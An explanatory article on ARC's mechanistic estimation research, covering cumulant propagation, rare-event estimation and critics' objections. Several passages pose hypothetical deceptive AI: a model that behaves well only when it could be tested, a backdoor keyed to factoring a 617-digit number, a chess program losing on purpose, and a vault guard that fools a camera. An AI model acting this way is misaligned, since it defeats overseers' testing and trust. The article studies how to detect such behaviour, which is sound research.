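ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator, a program that takes the network's weights, an explanation of those weights and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be about as long as the weights. For every possible setting of the weights, there must be some explanation with which the estimator meets three conditions:

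- It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, or less.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than the error from averaging those 1/ε² outputs.
- It is mechanistic, so it deduces the average from the weights and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore divides the network's input into two parts. The first part is chosen at random and serves as the question, and the estimator has to find the network's average output over all values of the second part. If the first part is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list every answer.

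Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis of its weights suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect such a small difference. Now suppose the explanation includes the fact that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Those bits have 1,024 possible combinations, so the estimator can try each one and get the exact average. The explanation doesn't have to mention the 49%, which is how the 1,024 outputs happened to turn out.

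With half as much time, the estimator could try 512 of the combinations and count each of the others as one half. If the outputs are effectively random, its typical error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. ARC expects the advantage to be modest in many cases like this, so it aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

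The hardness proofs don't rule this out, because the matching sampling principle requires the estimator only to be as accurate as sampling and gives it a helpful explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". ARC illustrates the idea by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start from 50% and adjust only for the numbers it has checked. Finding 20 more than expected, among a billion numbers, moves its estimate to 50.000002%. This is far more accurate than 52% if one number's result doesn't help predict another's. That seems to be true, but nobody has proved it. If there were a hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong until the estimator was given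 an explanation of the pattern.

A mechanistic estimator can check random cases but can't extrapolate from them. ARC applies the same rule inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume they are correlated on others. ARC is this strict because training might produce a model that behaves well whenever people could be testing it, but badly in some situation they never tried. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, so researchers can only test it on one kind of problem at a time.

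### Why an explanation should exist

ARC's confidence comes from the *no-coincidence principle*, the belief that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reason that doesn't take much longer to state than the pattern itself. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the chances for x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of twin primes below a million. There are actually 8,169, because the chances aren't independent. When x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which makes twin primes twice as common as independence suggests. Divisibility by 3 makes them a quarter less common, and larger primes have smaller effects. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 1.32, giving about 8,250.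 Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but arguments like this convince most mathematicians that there are.

ARC expects the same of neural networks. If a trained network is much more accurate than a rough analysis of its weights predicts, something in the weights must account for the difference, and an explanation can describe it. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though somewhat plausible. He points out that mathematicians have long used arguments of this kind, but nobody has created a formal language for them, and ARC would need one that a computer can use. Famous patterns in mathematics are also a biased sample, since patterns that nobody can explain are less likely to become famous.

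### Building the explanation during training

Because an explanation is useful only if it can be found, ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training program starts from a random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. A second program, the explainer, starts from the same seed, so it can follow every update to the weights. It must build the explanation within the same time and memory limits as the training program. The estimator must then match sampling on average over the possible seeds, instead of for every possible setting of the weights.

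If the explainer uses as much computation as training does, the total doubles. This would be expensive, but far less so than weight-sparse training.

Following the training is also how ARC proposes to handle obfuscation. The explainer can record each piece of structure as it forms, before a later step could scramble it. But this doesn't help people who download a network without a record of how it was trained.

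The explainer can also record facts that nobody could confirm from the weights. For example, a training program might try a huge number of random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. No structure in that network explains its average, which is extreme only because of how the program chose it. The explainer can record that choice, but the estimator has to use the record without being able to check it. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the accuracy guarantee would cover the training program, explainer and estimator together.

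### Following a distribution through the layers

The natural first case is a network with random weights, as every network has before training. It has learned nothing, so the estimator should need no explanation of it. ARC began with simpler problems of the same type, including estimating how often a random direction falls on the right side of every boundary in a random set. For this problem, ARC's program took the boundaries one at a time and kept a simplified formula for the region that remained.

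In May 2026, Wu and colleagues at ARC published *cumulant propagation*, a method for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how much each neuron's value varies, and covariances, which measure how much two neurons' values vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

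A small example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron receives x₁ and another receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Each replaces negative values with zero. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's.

| Stage | Averages | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two inputs | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
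| What the two neurons receive | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 |
| After replacing negatives with zero | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.18 |
| First result minus second | 0 | 0.32 | |

The last neuron also replaces negative values with zero. If the difference it receives followed a normal distribution, its average output would be 0.23, but the true average is 0.18. The estimate is too high because the difference between two such values is far from normal. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related values, so its input is much closer to normal. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

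Each higher order of correction adds many more numbers to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates, since the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is the same as that of 2 and 1. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate, because the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer and K is the highest order tracked. Wu and colleagues also found a more compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which reduces the work by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

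Adding orders was not enough to make the error fall this fast. The method tracks covariances through the step that removes negative values by using the first few terms of an infinite series. In a network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256. Each term contains a higher power of the covariance, so the terms shrink quickly. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which doesn't get smaller in a wider network, so leaving out terms causes an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such quantities separately and more precisely. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

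### How much computation it saves

Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method is therefore faster by a factor of n. The proof treats the number of layers as fixed and requires a fairly small ε. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input, though the researchers expect the result to hold more generally. Their experiments instead used the usual neurons, which replace negative values with zero.

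The experiments compared the two approaches at equal numbers of operations. For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method gave these results:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

In some tests with four hidden layers, the method matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. *Quasi-Monte Carlo*, a standard refinement of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

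The method's main weakness is depth. The researchers conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width, and K is the order of cumulants tracked. If the error grows at that rate, doubling the depth while tracking third-order cumulants makes it eight times larger, and doubling the width would bring it back down. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also notes that the method often takes more clock time than sampling despite using fewer operations, because the researchers did not seriously try to make it efficient on hardware.

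Even so, this is a proven shortcut for estimation. It applies to a narrow class of networks, those with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and nobody needs to know the average output of an untrained network. It also provides no evidence about how much work discovery takes, because these networks contain nothing for an explainer to find.

### Estimating rare events

The advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a probability. They allowed the method about as many operations as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, sampling is useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, because it usually finds no cases, and finding even one makes the estimate far too high. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities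 around 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well, over a thousand times as many.

ARC calls this task *low probability estimation*. An earlier study tested it on small trained language models. ARC reports that a method inspired by its ideas about explanations did better than plain sampling, but no better than searching for inputs that trigger the rare output. Searching is therefore the harder method to beat on trained networks.

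In some cases, a search must fail. A model could behave well until it reads the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can factorise. No tester could produce that input, but someone analysing the weights might find the check and see what happens when it succeeds. The estimated probability of the dangerous behaviour on ordinary inputs would still be astronomically small, so training the model to reduce that estimate might have no effect on the behaviour. An ARC researcher replying to Matolcsi counted small estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections.

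Cumulant propagation can also calculate how its estimate would change if each weight changed slightly, so it can train a network without running it on examples. Wu and colleagues trained networks 8 neurons wide this way to imitate random networks 16 neurons wide. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random.

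### A contest for deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on ARC's method. ARC says that its methods break down as depth grows, but it is very confident that they can be significantly improved. The networks still have random weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first networks are 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the total prize money is over $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the final networks as 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with submissions closing on 17 October 2026. Both phases allow roughly as many operations as 65,000 ordinary runs would take.

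ARC strongly expects the best possible methods to avoid sampling, but contestants may use any method. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entrant's report from August, describes an estimate that weights a form of propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. The report claims to improve on its baseline by about 25% on a public set of 100 networks, using 9% of the permitted operations. Averaging helps when the two methods make different errors, which partly cancel. If a mixture like this wins, the known mechanistic methods will still be missing something at that depth that sampling picks up, but a better mechanistic method could still exist.

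### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Wide random networks are part of the first case. ARC would then need a rule for updating the explanation after each training step, so that the estimates stay accurate as the network learns.

Cumulant propagation can't yet explain a trained network using no more compute than training took. In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants matter most, so the method can ignore the rest. Training can make a few particular high-order cumulants important, for example by producing a neuron that responds only to one combination of 20 inputs. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, but an explanation could identify the important ones so that the method tracks only those. ARC suspects that this can work.

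ARC has tried the idea on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The explanation is a set of tables describing how groups of inputs jointly affect the output. ARC believes a program can learn these tables alongside the training. To produce an estimate from the tables, the program must then sum an infinite series. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the program has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC had made substantial progress but had no complete solution when it described the work.

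Another idea is to treat a trained network as a typical example of a more structured kind of random network. If the weights look random except that the second half of a layer mirrors the first, for example, the estimator could use a method designed for random networks with that symmetry. The explanation would be a short description of the structure, much like the compressed descriptions used to define sophistication. ARC has found a problem with the simplest version of this idea. A network might first scramble its own weights and then use the scrambled values, so a short description of the original weights would be little help.

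In mid-2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The 432-weight network from *AlgZoo* is still unsolved.

### Inputs from the real world

A chatbot's inputs are messages from people, not normally distributed numbers. Reasoning about the model's weights can't establish how often people ask for help with homework, so that has to be measured. ARC accepts this and separates the model from its inputs. Training might have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. An estimator could therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically.

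This can work better than running the model on the samples. Suppose a model fails whenever its input exceeds 3, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown average, which is really 0. The true failure rate is 0.135%. With 100 samples, counting failures gives a typical error of about 0.37 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. If we instead use the samples to estimate the average and calculate the failure rate from the resulting normal distribution, the typical error falls to about 0.04 points.

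The calculation depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows for chatbot prompts. The example of the three conditions has the same weakness, because even a perfect account of the model can't show whether the conditions are independent among the inputs people send. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, though it now thinks they consist of well-defined technical questions.

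### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano, who shaped much of this programme, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every phenomenon in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

His argument for the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent, which now finds much more complicated patterns, may be able to explain those too. He puts the chance that this is right at "less than 50-50". In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason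 to think it feasible.

The history of mathematics supports the bet less than it may seem to, because some patterns that took minutes to notice took centuries to explain. Anyone listing primes by hand could have noticed that twin primes keep turning up, but the argument for the factor of 1.32 dates from the twentieth century. The bet also holds only if the work of explaining grows no faster than the work of training as networks get larger, and a collection of successes is little evidence about growth rates.

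Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically and efficiently finding explanations for models trained on real data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a discussion below the post, ARC says it would give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

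The same discussion uses a chess-playing program as an example. A successful estimator would predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes loses on purpose, the estimated chance of winning would be lower in the positions where it does. This would reveal the problem even though the explanation would not state it.

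### Objections from a former insider

Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. He thinks ARC may still produce some useful technique while pursuing them. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and there is nothing more to find in the weights. ARC has to accept such facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a fact about the data, the explanation would miss the kind of deception it is supposed to detect. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts ARC should accept without explanation.

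He also doubted that the search would look for the right explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that gets credit for deeper explanations might try to work out Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The search could then take far more computation than training did, and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous.

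A researcher who had returned to ARC answered both points in 2026. ARC had previously been willing to accept some mathematical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to accept only facts about outside data without explanation, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't count as a simple fact about the data.

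The explanation no longer has to cover every detail. It describes the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation when a question needs a more accurate answer. This plan is clearer than the earlier one and easier to prove wrong. But it doesn't include a procedure for finding the structure, and the researcher acknowledges that the changes make the programme look much more ambitious.

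Some of Matolcsi's other examples are harder to answer. If a model uses a search engine, an explanation of why it succeeds has to include facts about the internet. If it delegates work to people or to another AI system, the natural explanation is that they are competent and want to do the job. We explain the food on a shop's shelves in the same way, without knowing how it got there. That kind of explanation would be dangerous for an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, because "it is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both a system that protects the diamond and one that puts a photograph in front of the camera. ARC replies that its methods would have to learn the relevant facts about the outside world, and that it can't guarantee that every system a model might build will behave well.

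ARC's explanations grew out of assumptions about which parts of a system are independent. Another critic, commenting on an earlier overview of ARC's research, saw little evidence that this is the right basis for understanding every network. The critic compared it to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from ideas related to cellular automata, which could be interesting and useful without being the foundation of physics. A researcher at ARC called this probably the best critique of the programme so far, and replied that ARC was not committed to that form of explanation. The success with random networks doesn't settle the disagreement, because random weights are independent by construction, while trained weights depend on one another.
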